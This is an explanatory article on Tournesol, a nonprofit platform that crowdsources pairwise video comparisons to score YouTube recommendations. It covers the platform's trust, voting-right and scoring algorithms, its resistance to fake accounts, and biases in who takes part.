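# Tournesol: crowdsourced judgments for recommendation algorithms

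## What is Tournesol, and what does it ask people to do?

Tournesol (French for "sunflower") is an open-source website where volunteers compare YouTube videos. It is also the name of the Swiss nonprofit association behind the site. The site combines the volunteers' judgments into a public score for each video, which reflects how widely they collectively think services like YouTube should recommend it. The mathematician and science YouTuber Lê Nguyên Hoang co-founded the association in 2021. He and his colleagues run the site both to recommend videos to the public and to do research. They want to collect a large, secure database of human judgments that could one day guide recommendation algorithms elsewhere.

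### Recommendation, engagement and alignment

A recommendation algorithm is software that chooses which items, such as videos, to show each user. According to *Algorithmic literacy and media practices among young people in Brussels* (Malcorps, Claes and colleagues, 2023), it both helps people find their way through a mass of content and captures and holds their attention. In a 2021 post for Google, an engineer who had spent more than a decade building YouTube's system emphasized the help it gives, comparing it to the librarians of an immense library. The post said that recommendations accounted for more than half of all viewing on YouTube, more than subscriptions or search. The project's white paper, *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), cites a higher figure from the press, 70% of a billion hours a day.

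A recommendation algorithm needs a quantity to maximise, called its objective function. Algorithms that optimise for engagement use a measure of users' behaviour, such as clicks or minutes watched. This behaviour is easy to record and brings in advertising money, but people also click on things that they would not, on reflection, want more of. Hoang told VentureBeat that algorithms which maximise retention tend to recommend "sensationalist, divisive, and angering content". VentureBeat's main example comes from Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google computer scientist. In 2019 he found YouTube's algorithm recommending a Russia Today video about the Mueller report, the US government's account of Russian interference in the 2016 election, over hundreds of more popular videos from independent outlets. The video made false claims about the report and had only 50,000 views. This case shows that popularity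 alone did not determine what the algorithm recommended, but not how often the algorithm goes wrong.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want from it. Hoang and colleagues define the alignment problem in terms of the system's objective function, which must be "safe and desirable to optimize". For a video recommender, that would mean replacing or correcting minutes watched with a measure of what people judge worth recommending. Tournesol's scores could serve as that measure, although the white paper leaves open how best to use them.

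### History and people

Hoang said the idea came out of "five years of discussions" about the safety and ethics of large-scale algorithms with colleagues at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. His work on YouTube had made him worry about recommendation algorithms and troll campaigns. He and a few friends spent a year building the platform in their spare time, he told VentureBeat, and created the association in April 2021 to support it.

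The white paper appeared that summer with sixteen authors. Fifteen of them listed the association as an affiliation and six listed EPFL; others worked at institutions in France and Morocco. They included El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi of the École Polytechnique, who had already written *Le fabuleux chantier*, a book on making AI "robustly beneficial", with Hoang. Volunteers supplied much of the code. EPFL contributed some too, as did two technology companies, PolyConseil and Kleis, through a "Tech for Good" programme. Peva Blanchard of Kleis Technology later shared the lead authorship of *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) with Julien Fageot of Tournesol.

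Hoang studied at the École Polytechnique, earned his doctorate at Polytechnique Montréal and was a postdoc at MIT before joining EPFL, where SICT Doctoral School's *Lê Nguyên Hoang* describes him as an AI security researcher and computer science communicator. His French-language channel, Science4All, has more than 220,000 subscribers. He has since left EPFL, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, an undated profile that lists him as Tournesol's co-founder and president. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) lists him under both Tournesol and Calicarpa, an information security and machine learning company. Sébastien Rouault, who also co-wrote the white paper, co-founded Calicarpa in 2023, according to Swiss Cyber Storm's *Dr. Sébastien Rouault*. By February 2026, *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) listed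 Hoang only under Tournesol.

Money has been a concern from the start. In 2021 the association was looking for funds to hire developers. In May 2026 Tournesol was still using its page in the Firefox add-on store to ask users for small contributions towards the extension's development. Universities probably fund part of the research, since two of Hoang's co-authors on the 2026 paper list both the association and a post at EPFL or in Grenoble. These affiliations don't show whom the association employs.

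### One contribution, step by step

A contributor first picks two videos they have watched, then uses a slider to report which is better and by how much. In the version that Hoang and colleagues describe, the slider runs from 0 to 100, where 0 means the left video is far better, 100 means the right one is, and 50 means the two deserve similar scores. The scale has since changed to one from -10 to 10, according to the revised version of *Tournesol* (2022), a later paper about the platform.

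Tournesol shows only one criterion by default, "Should be largely recommended", where "largely" means "widely". Contributors judge which video should be recommended more widely, which may not be the one they enjoyed more. For example, someone may love a two-hour lecture on topology but think that few other people should get it on their home page. The founders made this the only default because it is closest to the decision a recommendation algorithm makes, and because they feared that a long questionnaire would drive newcomers away.

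Contributors can also judge videos on nine optional criteria. A video that scores high on "reliable and not misleading" should improve nearly every viewer's understanding of the world, even given their biases. "Important and actionable" covers information with major consequences and plans that would have a large effect. "Layman-friendly" is about how accessible a video is to a very large audience. A video scores high on "resilience to backfiring risks" if it is safe to recommend to all sorts of people, with little danger that they will misunderstand it. The other five criteria are "engaging and thought-provoking", "encourages better habits", "clear and pedagogical", "diversity and inclusion", and "entertaining and relaxing".

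The project's wiki has longer definitions of the criteria, but the founders warn researchers not to expect most contributors to read them. Contributors will mostly go by a criterion's name, so the optional scores capture what they take "reliable" or "important" to mean, which may differ from the definitions. In the spring 2021 data, most criteria correlated only weakly with one another, but reliability, clarity and resilience to backfiring overlapped enough for the founders to call them "somewhat redundant". Perhaps good explainers tend to have all three qualities, or perhaps contributors do not distinguish between them.

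Contributors can also state their confidence on each criterion, from 0 to 3. A 0 has the same effect as skipping the criterion, and in the 2021 system the confidence level affected how much the judgment counted. The site logs response times and slider movements, which the founders hope will help distinguish considered judgments from hasty ones.

Finally, contributors choose whether to mark each video as public or private. A comparison enters the public dataset only if the contributor has marked both videos as public. If either is private, the comparison stays on Tournesol's server but still influences the scores. Hoang and colleagues encourage contributors to make their judgments public for research, but accept that social and political pressure makes some judgments dangerous to publish. The later scoring system gives private judgments half the weight of public ones. Contributors who keep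 judgments private must also trust the association, whose server holds all the private data. The founders would like to remove that single point of failure, and listed it in 2021 as an open research problem.

Contributors cannot see how others have voted while they compare videos. This helps prevent earlier votes from influencing later ones. VentureBeat notes that on sites such as Reddit, a single extra upvote can set off a run of further upvotes. The protection is only partial, because Tournesol's browser extension was already displaying a video's global score on its YouTube page in 2021, and a contributor who uses it may well know the score before judging the video.

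### Why comparisons and not stars

Tournesol asks contributors to compare two videos, although asking them to rate each video from one to five stars would be simpler. The founders had two main worries about star ratings. The first was that contributors overuse the ends of the scale, so that a great many videos get top marks and can't be told apart. The second was that people use the same scale differently. In their example, a mathematics video whose reviewers are all extremely rigorous may get a lower reliability score than a video on another topic with easygoing reviewers, even though it is no less reliable. A strict reviewer who compares two videos is strict with both, so much of the strictness cancels out.

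Contributors can still differ in how they use the comparison slider. The white paper contrasts two who had judged similar videos. "aidjango" kept close to the middle, while "le_science4all", an account that shares the name of Hoang's channel, went much further towards the extremes. Hoang and colleagues concluded that differences between these two people's scores would come from rating style and not from real disagreement. Comparisons are better at showing which video a contributor rates higher than at showing by how much, and the scoring software has to account for differences in style.

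Later research mostly supports the founders' choice. Oscar Villemaud and two co-authors show in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) that a fine-grained ranking takes more queries with ratings than with comparisons, even if nobody makes a mistake. This is because the rating scale is coarse, so it can't distinguish two videos with the same grade, even if one is much better. This matters for a recommender, which has to choose among the top few videos. Villemaud is close to the project, but the wider literature also favors comparisons. In their review of it, Fageot and colleagues know of only one work that argues for ratings.

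Comparing two videos requires keeping both in mind, which takes effort when they are long. The revised version of the 2022 *Tournesol* paper acknowledges that this more demanding task means "lower user retention". Fageot and colleagues see some benefit in the added effort. They point out that nearly anyone can rate a climate denialist's video as harmful without much thought, whereas deciding which of two sound climate explainers deserves more viewers takes reflection and teaches more. This may well be true of the people who stay, but it doesn't help Tournesol get the large number of contributors it needs. Hoang named lack of data as the project's main limitation "by far".

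Hoang and his co-authors have since moved towards asking people for both comparisons and ratings. Their 2026 model, SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings), treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. Each video a has a hidden score θ<sub>a</sub>, and the imaginary item has a score θ<sub>0</sub>, which the model learns from the data. A comparison between a and b depends on θ<sub>a</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub>, and a rating of a depends on θ<sub>a</sub> − θ<sub>0</sub>. A favourable rating means that the video beat the imaginary item. The model can therefore use both kinds of answer to estimate scores on a single scale.

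The team tested the model on simulated data with 100 items whose true scores they knew. When a rating and a comparison took the same effort, the mix of the two hardly mattered, and comparisons alone did slightly better. The team then looked for conditions under which a mix would do best. They made a comparison take three or eight times as much effort as a rating, gave a few items very high true scores, and counted errors about the best items most heavily. The simulated user first rated randomly chosen items, and the program then favoured the items that seemed best when it chose pairs to compare. Under these conditions a mix did best. In the most striking run, the correlation between estimated and true scores (weighted towards the top items) rose from about 0.6 with either method alone to over 0.9 with both, and it stayed near 0.9 as long as each method got at least a tenth of the effort.

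That run allowed effort equivalent to 100,000 ratings for 100 items, or a thousand ratings per item from what the model treats as one user. No real person rates a video a thousand times, as the authors more or less acknowledge. The simulation gives a plausible reason to collect quick ratings first and save comparisons for the contenders, but it would take an experiment with people to show whether volunteers would behave this way or return more often. Tournesol's extension was still asking for comparisons in May 2026.

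### Where the scores appear

The website lists recommended videos and lets visitors search them. Each visitor can set how much each criterion matters, and the site ranks videos by the weighted sum of their scores. A teacher might give more weight to "clear and pedagogical" and less to "entertaining and relaxing". A weighted sum is easy to understand, but it lets a strength make up for any weakness, so a misleading video can still rank well if it is entertaining enough. The founders wrote that a reasonably reliable video is vastly better than a misleading one, while an extremely reliable video is not vastly better than a reasonably reliable one, and no fixed weight on reliability can express both. In 2021 they left the right formula to future research.

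Because most people who watch YouTube will never visit a separate site, the association also offers a browser extension for Chrome and Firefox. It shows Tournesol's recommendations on the YouTube home page, even to people without a Tournesol account. Contributors can use it to compare videos they have just watched or add them to a "rate later" list. They can also import their YouTube history, so they don't have to remember what they have seen. The Chrome store listed 4,000 users for the April 2025 version, and the Firefox store listed 1,707 in May 2026, which are small numbers compared with YouTube's audience.

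Anyone can also download the public judgments from the website under a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse with attribution and requires people who adapt the data to share the result on the same terms. Beyond these terms, the founders ask people not to use the data to target advertisements, and to take care that new uses do not give contributors a reason to misreport their opinions. Contributors who know that honest answers will be used against their interests may stop giving them, and the dataset would then lose its value.

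## How does Tournesol turn comparisons into scores that are hard to manipulate?

Anyone can open a Tournesol account, so someone who wants to promote or bury a video can submit false judgments. One person can also run many fake accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The 2021 white paper *Tournesol* notes that Facebook had to remove 6 billion fake accounts within a year.

The project's main security goal is Lipschitz resilience, a guarantee that a contributor can move a result by at most a fixed amount per unit of voting right. A voting right is the weight given to a contributor's judgment on a given video, from 0 to 1. Since September 2023, Tournesol has used an open-source program called Solidago, which works in six steps. It assigns trust to accounts, sets their voting rights, infers each contributor's individual scores, puts those scores on a common scale, combines them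 into global scores, and converts the results for display.

### The method of 2021

Tournesol's first scoring system, based on a framework called Licchavi, computed individual and global scores together. It looked for the scores that minimised this loss, a measure of how badly they fit the data:

Σ ℓ(θ<sub>nv</sub> − θ<sub>nw</sub>, r) + λ Σ w<sub>nv</sub> |θ<sub>nv</sub> − ρ<sub>v</sub>| + νλ Σ ρ<sub>v</sub>²

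Here θ<sub>nv</sub> is contributor n's score for video v, ρ<sub>v</sub> is the video's global score, and r is the slider position, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The first term penalises individual scores that disagree with the contributor's comparisons. The second pulls individual and global scores together, and the third pulls global scores towards zero. The founders set λ and ν to 1. Because the second term uses the distance rather than its square, a contributor with extreme opinions pulls no harder on the global score than one with moderate opinions. The weight w<sub>nv</sub> grew with the number of times the contributor had compared the video. Three comparisons gave half the maximum influence, and nine gave 75%.

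The weak point was the loss ℓ, which came from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for turning wins and losses into scores. It depends only on the product of r and the score gap. When a contributor leaves the slider in the middle, r is 0, so the loss is the same whatever the two scores are. Someone who carefully judged two videos to be equally good therefore had no more effect than someone who had not answered. The founders pointed out this flaw and called for a better model.

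### Trust

Solidago first gives every account a trust score between 0 and 1. Contributors are "pretrusted" if they have verified an email address from a domain where fake accounts are hard to create in bulk, such as @epfl.ch or @who.int. Pretrusted contributors start at 0.8, and everyone else starts at 0. Tournesol's managers choose the domains by hand and exclude Gmail, as well as personal domains, whose owners or hackers could create any number of addresses.

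Email checks alone would shut out most of the public. Cryptocurrencies keep out fake accounts by making participants spend computing power or put up money, but the 2022 paper *Tournesol*, in its August 2023 version, rejects these methods because they favour the rich. Tournesol lets contributors vouch for each other instead. A vouch is a statement that another account belongs to a real person who has no other account. An algorithm called LipschiTrust then computes the trust t<sub>m</sub> of each contributor m:

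t<sub>m</sub> = min(1, p<sub>m</sub> + 0.8 × Σ<sub>n</sub> t<sub>n</sub> / (k<sub>n</sub> + 5))

The starting trust p<sub>m</sub> is 0.8 or 0. The sum runs over everyone who vouched for m, and k<sub>n</sub> is the number of people n has vouched for. Tournesol's *Trust propagation*, a page of Solidago's documentation, explains the 5 as an imaginary "sink" that counts as five extra people. Because of the sink, vouching for a second person reduces the first person's share only from a sixth to a seventh, instead of halving it, so contributors have little reason to withhold vouches.

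Suppose a pretrusted contributor with a trust of 0.8 vouches for one newcomer and nobody else. The newcomer gets a trust of 0.8 × 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.11. The newcomer would need several such vouches to become as influential as someone with a university email address. An account has no trust unless a chain of vouches connects it to a pretrusted contributor, so a thousand fake accounts that vouch only for each other all stay at zero.

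A dishonest pretrusted contributor can do more harm, by vouching for fake accounts that vouch for further fake accounts. The factor of 0.8 limits the first layer of accounts to 0.8 of the contributor's own trust, the next to 0.64, and so on. The *Tournesol* paper proves that these vouches can never add more than four times the contributor's own trust, however many fake accounts there are. A contributor who starts at 0.8 can therefore add up to 3.2, for a total of 4. That is as much trust as four fully trusted people have, which matters a great deal on a video that only a handful of people have judged.

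### Voting rights

If voting rights were equal to trust, contributors with no trust would have no say. Solidago gives them some, but limits how much they can have together on any one video. It first adds up the trust of everyone who has judged the video, counting private judgments at half weight. It then allows a total excess, meaning voting rights beyond what trust alone would justify, of

2 + 0.1 × (total trust)

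The software raises the voting rights of the least trusted contributors to a common minimum, set as high as this allowance permits. Anyone whose trust is above the minimum keeps a voting right equal to their trust. Finally, the software halves the voting rights of contributors who judged the video privately.

If 10 fully trusted and 100 completely untrusted contributors have publicly judged a video, the allowance for the untrusted ones is 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, so each gets a voting right of 0.03. If someone then adds 900 fake accounts, all 1,000 untrusted accounts still share 3, at 0.003 each. The attacker now holds 2.7 of that total, and the joint voting right of the 100 honest newcomers has dropped from 3 to 0.3. The cap therefore protects trusted contributors from fake accounts much better than it protects people who have not found anyone to vouch for them.

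The fixed 2 in the formula gives untrusted users larger voting rights on videos that few people have judged. If only two people have judged a video and both have zero trust, each gets a full voting right of 1.

### Individual scores

To infer what each contributor thinks of each video, Solidago uses a family of models from Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*. These extend the 1952 model to sliders. For each contributor and each criterion separately, the software finds the scores θ that minimise

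(1/2σ²) Σ θ<sub>a</sub>² + Σ [ln(sinh(θ<sub>ab</sub>) / θ<sub>ab</sub>) − r<sub>ab</sub>θ<sub>ab</sub>]

where θ<sub>ab</sub> is the gap θ<sub>a</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub>, and r<sub>ab</sub> is the slider position, positive if the contributor prefers a. The first sum is a prior, an assumption that scores are probably not far from zero, and Tournesol sets σ to 7. The second sum measures how well the scores fit the comparisons.

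Without the prior, a single comparison gives the score gap at which coth(θ<sub>ab</sub>) − 1/θ<sub>ab</sub> equals r<sub>ab</sub>. A slider halfway to one side (r = 0.5) gives a gap of about 1.8, which the prior reduces to about 1.7 if the contributor has made no other comparison. Pushing the slider all the way gives a gap of 9.9, so the second half of the slider's travel adds far more to the gap than the first. With the slider in the middle, the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal, so "equally good" now pulls the scores together, which fixes the flaw in the 2021 method.

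The exact formula assumes that a contributor who compares two equally good videos is equally likely to put the slider anywhere from one end to the other. This is odd, since most people would surely stay near the middle. Fageot and colleagues list a variant that assumes they do, but Tournesol uses the uniform one.

They prove that every model in the family is monotone, meaning that if a contributor moves a slider further towards a video, that video's score rises. Many other methods of learning from preferences don't guarantee this basic property. They also prove that one new or altered comparison has a bounded effect on a contributor's scores. At Tournesol's settings the bound is about 277 points, which is far too loose to prevent manipulation, since a single extreme comparison moves the scores by only about 7 points on the same measure. Contributors also control their own comparisons and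 can produce whatever scores they like, so the protection against manipulation has to come from the other steps.

This model can't estimate how a contributor would score a video they haven't compared. In 2025, Fageot and colleagues proposed an extension that can, using information about how videos resemble each other. It stays monotone if the information meets certain mathematical conditions, and it improved accuracy most when data were scarce. Tournesol's *Pipeline* documentation page, which lists Solidago's default settings, still has the uniform model without this extension.

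### A common scale

Individual scores from different people are not yet comparable, partly because people rate in different styles. Each contributor's raw scores also always average zero, so someone who has compared only superb lectures gets the same average as someone who has compared only bad ones.

An algorithm called Mehestan corrects both by comparing two contributors' scores for the same videos. Suppose Alice's scores for three videos are 0, 1 and 2, and Bob's are 1, 4 and 7. Bob's gaps are three times as large as Alice's, so multiplying her scores by 3 and adding 1 makes them match his. With many contributors, the scores never match this exactly, so Mehestan estimates the multiplier and the shift from many pairs of contributors, using averages that no single contributor can move far.

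Matching every contributor's scale to every other's would be slow on Tournesol's server, which had four processor cores in August 2023, and unreliable, because most contributors have few videos in common. Tournesol therefore picks up to 100 of its most active contributors as calibrators, matches their scales to each other, and then fits everyone else's scales to theirs. In the 2023 version, calibrators needed a trust score of only 0.1, which the newcomer in the earlier example would just have reached with a single vouch. The *Tournesol* paper acknowledges that this step favours accuracy over security, because it gives calibrators a lot of weight. A dishonest calibrator could therefore distort how other people's honest opinions are scaled.

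Solidago then rescales and shifts everyone's scores. It divides them by a measure of spread chosen to fit 90% of them, because some lie more than 30 standard deviations from the mean and would distort an ordinary measure. It also shifts the scores so that about 15% of them fall below zero. Contributors mostly compare videos they consider good, so a typical Tournesol video is probably better than a random one from YouTube, but without the shift it would score 0, the same as an unrated video. This is a sensible guess about volunteers' habits, although the shift also favours a bad video that someone has added to promote it.

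### Combination and display

In 2023 Tournesol combined individual scores with a regularised median. Leaving aside the software's allowance for uncertain scores, the global score ρ of a video is the number that minimises

ρ²/(2L) + Σ w<sub>n</sub> |ρ − θ<sub>n</sub>|

where w<sub>n</sub> is each contributor's voting right, θ<sub>n</sub> is their scaled score, and L is 0.1. The first term holds the result near zero. Each contributor pulls it towards their own score with a force that depends on their voting right and not on how extreme the score is. One full voting right can move the result by 0.1 from where it would otherwise be. For display, Solidago then converts ρ to 100ρ/√(1 + ρ²), which always lies between −100 and 100.

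If three contributors with full voting rights each score a video at +2, the global score is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, displayed as 28.7. If a hostile fourth contributor, also with a full voting right, then scores it at −1000, the global score falls to 0.2, displayed as 19.6. A plain mean would have fallen from 2 to −248.5. A score of −1 from the hostile contributor would have lowered the global score by the same amount, so the contributor gained nothing by exaggerating.

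Because of this caution, a global score reflects how many people have judged a video as well as how good they think it is, so an excellent video that few contributors have seen can't get a high score. With ten contributors at +2, the displayed score would be 70.7, and it takes twenty to reach the full 89.4.

Tournesol recommends only videos with a displayed score of at least 20, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.204. Under the regularised median, a video needs more than two full voting rights to reach that score, and therefore at least three contributors. Accounts with no trust can't reach it alone, because their combined voting right never exceeds 2, which limits the score to 19.6, only 0.4 short of the threshold. But one pretrusted contributor with a trust of 0.8, helped by ten untrusted accounts, would have a joint voting right of 2.88 and could raise a video that nobody else had judged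 to 27.7.

Solidago now uses the 20% quantile by default instead of the median, again with regularisation. Roughly, contributors with 80% of the voting rights score the video above this level. If 600 fully trusted contributors score a video at +2 and 400 score it at −2, the median is +2 but the 20% quantile is −2. A video now needs broad approval to do well, so one that most contributors love but a large minority hate will not. Low scores also affect the result more than high ones, so three enthusiasts may no longer be enough to reach the threshold, and the attack with ten untrusted accounts becomes harder too.

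The same change makes it easier to suppress a video. Anyone who controls more than a fifth of the voting rights on a video can push its global score below zero. In the earlier example, untrusted accounts held 3 of the 13 units of voting right, or 23%. If those accounts were all fake and hostile, they could do this to a video that all ten trusted contributors rated highly. At Tournesol's settings, a video is only safe from this once it has about 14 fully trusted contributors. The quantile is therefore better at preventing bad recommendations than at protecting good videos from sabotage.

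### Remaining weaknesses

The mathematical guarantees cover separate steps, such as the spread of trust or the combination of scores. They don't establish a limit on how much one person can change the final scores through all six steps together, and the scaling step gives up some security by design.

The system is also not fully strategyproof, meaning that contributors do not always do best by reporting what they really think. The white paper cited a strategyproofness theorem for Licchavi but acknowledged that it "does not quite apply" to Tournesol, mainly because the theorem assumes questions about one score at a time, while a comparison affects two. Someone who cares a lot about one video may rank it above one they consider better and accept that this lowers the other video's score. Solidago removes much of the benefit of exaggerating, but it does not rule out this kind of lie.

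Outsiders can check public comparisons for suspicious patterns, but they can't check private ones. The *Tournesol* paper calls this a vulnerability. Halving the weight of private comparisons limits the damage from manipulation but doesn't make it easier to detect. Contributors who keep their judgments private also run some risk, because as of August 2023 Tournesol did not use differential privacy, a technique that limits how much published results can reveal about any one person. Someone with the public data and the open-source code might be able to work out part of a contributor's private judgments from their effect on the global scores.

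## How much has Tournesol collected, from whom, and does it work?

The September 2024 revision of *Tournesol*, the paper on the scoring system, reports that more than 10,000 active users had made 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, or about 19 comparisons per user. Every comparison involves two videos, so the average video had appeared in about 11 comparisons, some of them probably by the same person. The average video therefore had fewer than the roughly 14 fully trusted contributors needed to prevent untrusted accounts from sinking its score.

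### Growth and concentration

In May 2021 the database was still small enough for the founders to draw every video and every contributor as a separate sunflower on a chart. They hoped to have a usable database by the end of that year, according to *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, a forum post written a month after the site opened to contributors. Over roughly the next three years, contributors added an average of about 150 comparisons a day.

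The 2021 chart had a dense centre, but many videos were only weakly connected to the rest. Two videos can be placed on the same scale only if a chain of comparisons links them, and someone who makes 19 comparisons can link at most 20 videos. The founders wanted the site to suggest pairs that would fill the gaps, but they also wanted to keep the task easy by suggesting videos the contributor had just watched. These aims often conflict, because the most informative pair may include a video the contributor has forgotten or never seen.

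Contributions are very uneven. The white paper *Tournesol* reported that a few people had made most of the comparisons and that the majority had made very few. The founders were not too worried, since the scoring limits how much one person can change a video's score. But someone who has judged 2,000 videos can still influence the scores of all of them. The most active contributors also serve as calibrators, so everyone else's scores have to fit their scales.

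Community Notes, the system in which X users write and rate notes that add context to posts, has a similar problem. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) used the full public dataset from January 2021 to December 2025 to replay the selection of notes with different sets of raters, and found that a very active minority affected the outcomes. Anyone could try something similar with Tournesol's public comparisons and open-source code, although the private comparisons would be missing.

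It is hard to tell whether activity has grown since the browser extension's April 2025 update. The association has kept working on the software. Its Chrome extension went from version 3.8.2 in April 2025 to 3.11.0 in February 2026, and its Firefox extension reached 3.11.2 that May. The Chrome extension had "4K+" users in February 2026, but this figure is so rounded that the number of users could have risen or fallen a lot without changing it. Many of these users may never compare anything, since the extension also shows recommendations to people without an account. The number of new comparisons each month would measure activity much better.

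### Simulated attacks

Nobody knows the true score of a real video, so the team tested Solidago on invented data. They ran a simulation with 30 users and 50 items 100 times. They varied the share of hostile users, who scored items the opposite way from honest users, and the resilience setting, which determines how far one user can move a result.

The *Tournesol* paper reports a trade-off between resilience and accuracy, since settings that limit the damage from hostile users also limit what the system can learn from honest ones. With the regularised median and Tournesol's setting of L = 0.1, three contributors with full voting rights can raise a video's score to at most 0.3. If all three score one video at +0.5 and another at +5, both get 0.3, so the scores don't show which is better. With L = 1, the two videos would get 0.5 and 3, but a single hostile contributor could pull the second video's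 score down by 1 point, ten times as far as with L = 0.1.

Fageot and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in SCoRa, their model for combining comparisons with ratings. A stronger prior keeps scores closer to zero, which reduces the effect of a false judgment but makes the scores fit honest data less well. They also found that SCoRa recovered reasonable scores when simulated users didn't answer as the model assumed. This is reassuring because real people won't either, but the test only covered honest mistakes, so it doesn't show that SCoRa can resist sabotage.

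Several features of the Solidago simulation favour the system. Pretrusted users are always honest, so the simulation leaves out the most dangerous kind of attacker, a dishonest or hacked university account. The simulated attackers are also rather crude. A real troll might try to bury one video out of 50 and judge the rest honestly to avoid suspicion. Such an attack could succeed completely and barely change the average accuracy.

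The simulated world is also much smaller than the real one. A Tournesol user who makes 19 comparisons can judge at most 38 of 35,000 videos, or about 0.1%, so two users will often have no videos in common. This makes it harder to put their scores on a common scale. The configuration for the simulations also uses a median, while Tournesol now uses the 20% quantile, which makes it easier for a minority to suppress a video. The simulations are useful for choosing settings, but they don't show how well the live site would withstand an attack.

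### The consensus test

The team tested how the 20% quantile changed the ranking of 484 videos that contributors had compared many times, only about 1.4% of the database. Politicised videos lost the most places, along with videos on topics such as meat. The setting therefore does what its designers intended, at least on videos with enough comparisons.

Whether this is good depends on why a minority objects to a video. Suppose 20 fully trusted contributors have judged two videos. All of them give a trigonometry lesson +1. Fifteen give a film about meat and the climate +3, and the other five give it −1. Leaving regularisation aside, the film wins under the median, +3 to +1. Under the 20% quantile, it gets −1 and loses. The result is the same whether the five objectors spotted a false statistic or simply dislike being told to eat less meat.

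Caution is reasonable because a recommendation algorithm can show a video to millions of people who did not ask for it, and a video that angers a quarter of them may do harm even if it is accurate. Anyone who wants to see it can still search for it. But the founders also worry about topics such as vaccination and climate change, where misconceptions are common. A fifth of contributors could easily be wrong on those topics, and the quantile gives them close to a veto. A system built to promote important information could end up mostly recommending good videos on uncontroversial subjects such as trigonometry.

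The optional criteria could help separate the two cases. If the objectors to the meat film still scored it high on "reliable and not misleading", their objection would probably not be about accuracy. If they scored it low on reliability too, someone would have to check the film itself. This would only work for videos where enough people had filled in the optional criteria, and some objectors would no doubt mark down the reliability of anything they disliked.

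The test also measures division among Tournesol's contributors, who may not be divided as the public is. If nearly all of them share a political outlook, a video that pleases them and offends everyone else will keep its rank. Community Notes tries to avoid this by looking for agreement between raters who have usually disagreed in the past. Tournesol's 20% quantile ignores past disagreement, so a fifth of the voting rights counts the same whoever holds it.

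The Community Notes approach also has problems, as some notes reach consensus, appear under a post and later disappear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reran the selection without potentially polarised ratings to test whether they contributed to the disappearances. Tournesol's global scores can also change as new people join, so a video that looks uncontroversial after 20 judgments may look controversial after 200.

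### Who takes part, and what they judge

Tournesol's contributors are volunteers, and the founders guessed from other online projects that young, technically minded men would be overrepresented. That seems a good guess, since many people probably heard of the site through a science channel. VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* adds that people passionate about a cause may sign up to make sure their side's votes count, while others never hear of the project or lack the equipment to take part.

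Such imbalances can affect recommendations even if everyone is honest. VentureBeat cites a 2020 paper on a popular dataset of film ratings, which contained more ratings from men than from women. An algorithm trained on that dataset could give women less relevant suggestions. Tournesol instead asks contributors what should be recommended widely, so they are supposed to think of other people too. But a 25-year-old programmer's judgment of what a retired farmer should watch still reflects the programmer's own perspective.

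Contributors also choose which videos to judge, and they mostly choose ones they like. The founders inferred this from the 2021 scores, in which more than 50 videos were not beaten on all ten criteria by any other video. Many more would have joined this group if three or fewer rivals had been removed. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because with ten criteria many videos would be unbeaten anyway. The inference is still plausible, since few volunteers will spend time comparing two videos they consider worthless.

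As a result, the database is better for choosing among good videos than for identifying bad ones. It may also mislead researchers studying how the criteria are related. The founders found weaker correlations between criteria among the top 10% of videos than among all of them, and attributed this to Berkson's paradox. A video can reach the top by being very clear or very reliable, so the two qualities appear less closely linked among top videos than they are in general. If contributors only add videos they already consider good, the whole database is filtered in a similar way, and qualities that are correlated across YouTube may look unrelated in it.

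People's choice of what to judge can also affect accuracy. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated raters and notes with opposing biases and varied which notes the raters chose. When raters preferred notes from the other side, the system suppressed fewer good notes and let through fewer bad ones. Tournesol's volunteers seem to do the opposite and pick videos they already favour. The two systems calculate their results differently, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the finding suggests that asking volunteers to judge a few videos they wouldn't usually watch could be worthwhile.

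### Herding

Contributors who use the extension will often see a video's global score before they judge it, so earlier votes can still influence later ones. On Reddit, upvotes attract more upvotes, and VentureBeat reports two explanations from Sean Taylor, a Facebook social scientist who co-wrote a study of the effect. People who are unsure what to think may take a high score as a sign of quality, or the high score may attract attention and therefore more votes.

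The second effect matters even if nobody changes their mind, because a video's global score on Tournesol partly reflects how many people have judged it. A video that scores above the threshold of 20 can appear among the recommendations, where more contributors will watch and judge it than an equally good video at 19, and its score then rises further.

The association could measure this by hiding the scores from a random half of the extension's users and comparing their judgments with the other half's. To separate the two effects, it would need to compare both how people scored the videos and which videos they chose to judge.

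### Proposed remedies

One remedy for unequal participation is to give underrepresented groups more weight. Suppose 90 men and 10 women, all fully trusted, have judged a video, and the association wants each group to have half the influence. A voting right can't exceed 1, so the software would have to cut each man's voting right to 1/9. The sum of the voting rights would fall from 100 to 20, and the global score would have much less support.

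The security problem is worse, because contributors supply their own demographic details and an attacker can lie about them. If someone with ten fully trusted accounts registered them all as women, those accounts would hold half of the women's share, or 25% of the total, compared with only 9% without reweighting. Under the 20% quantile, a 25% share could push the video's score below zero, while 9% would have little effect. Stricter identity checks would help, but contributors would have to hand over more private information, and people in vulnerable minorities may have the best reasons to refuse.

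The founders also want to give experts more weight on technical subjects. They link this to the jury problem studied by the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician. If 11 people judge a claim independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, because a misconception is widespread, that falls to about 25%, and adding more people lowers it further. Giving more weight to people who know the subject could make the group more likely to be right than wrong.

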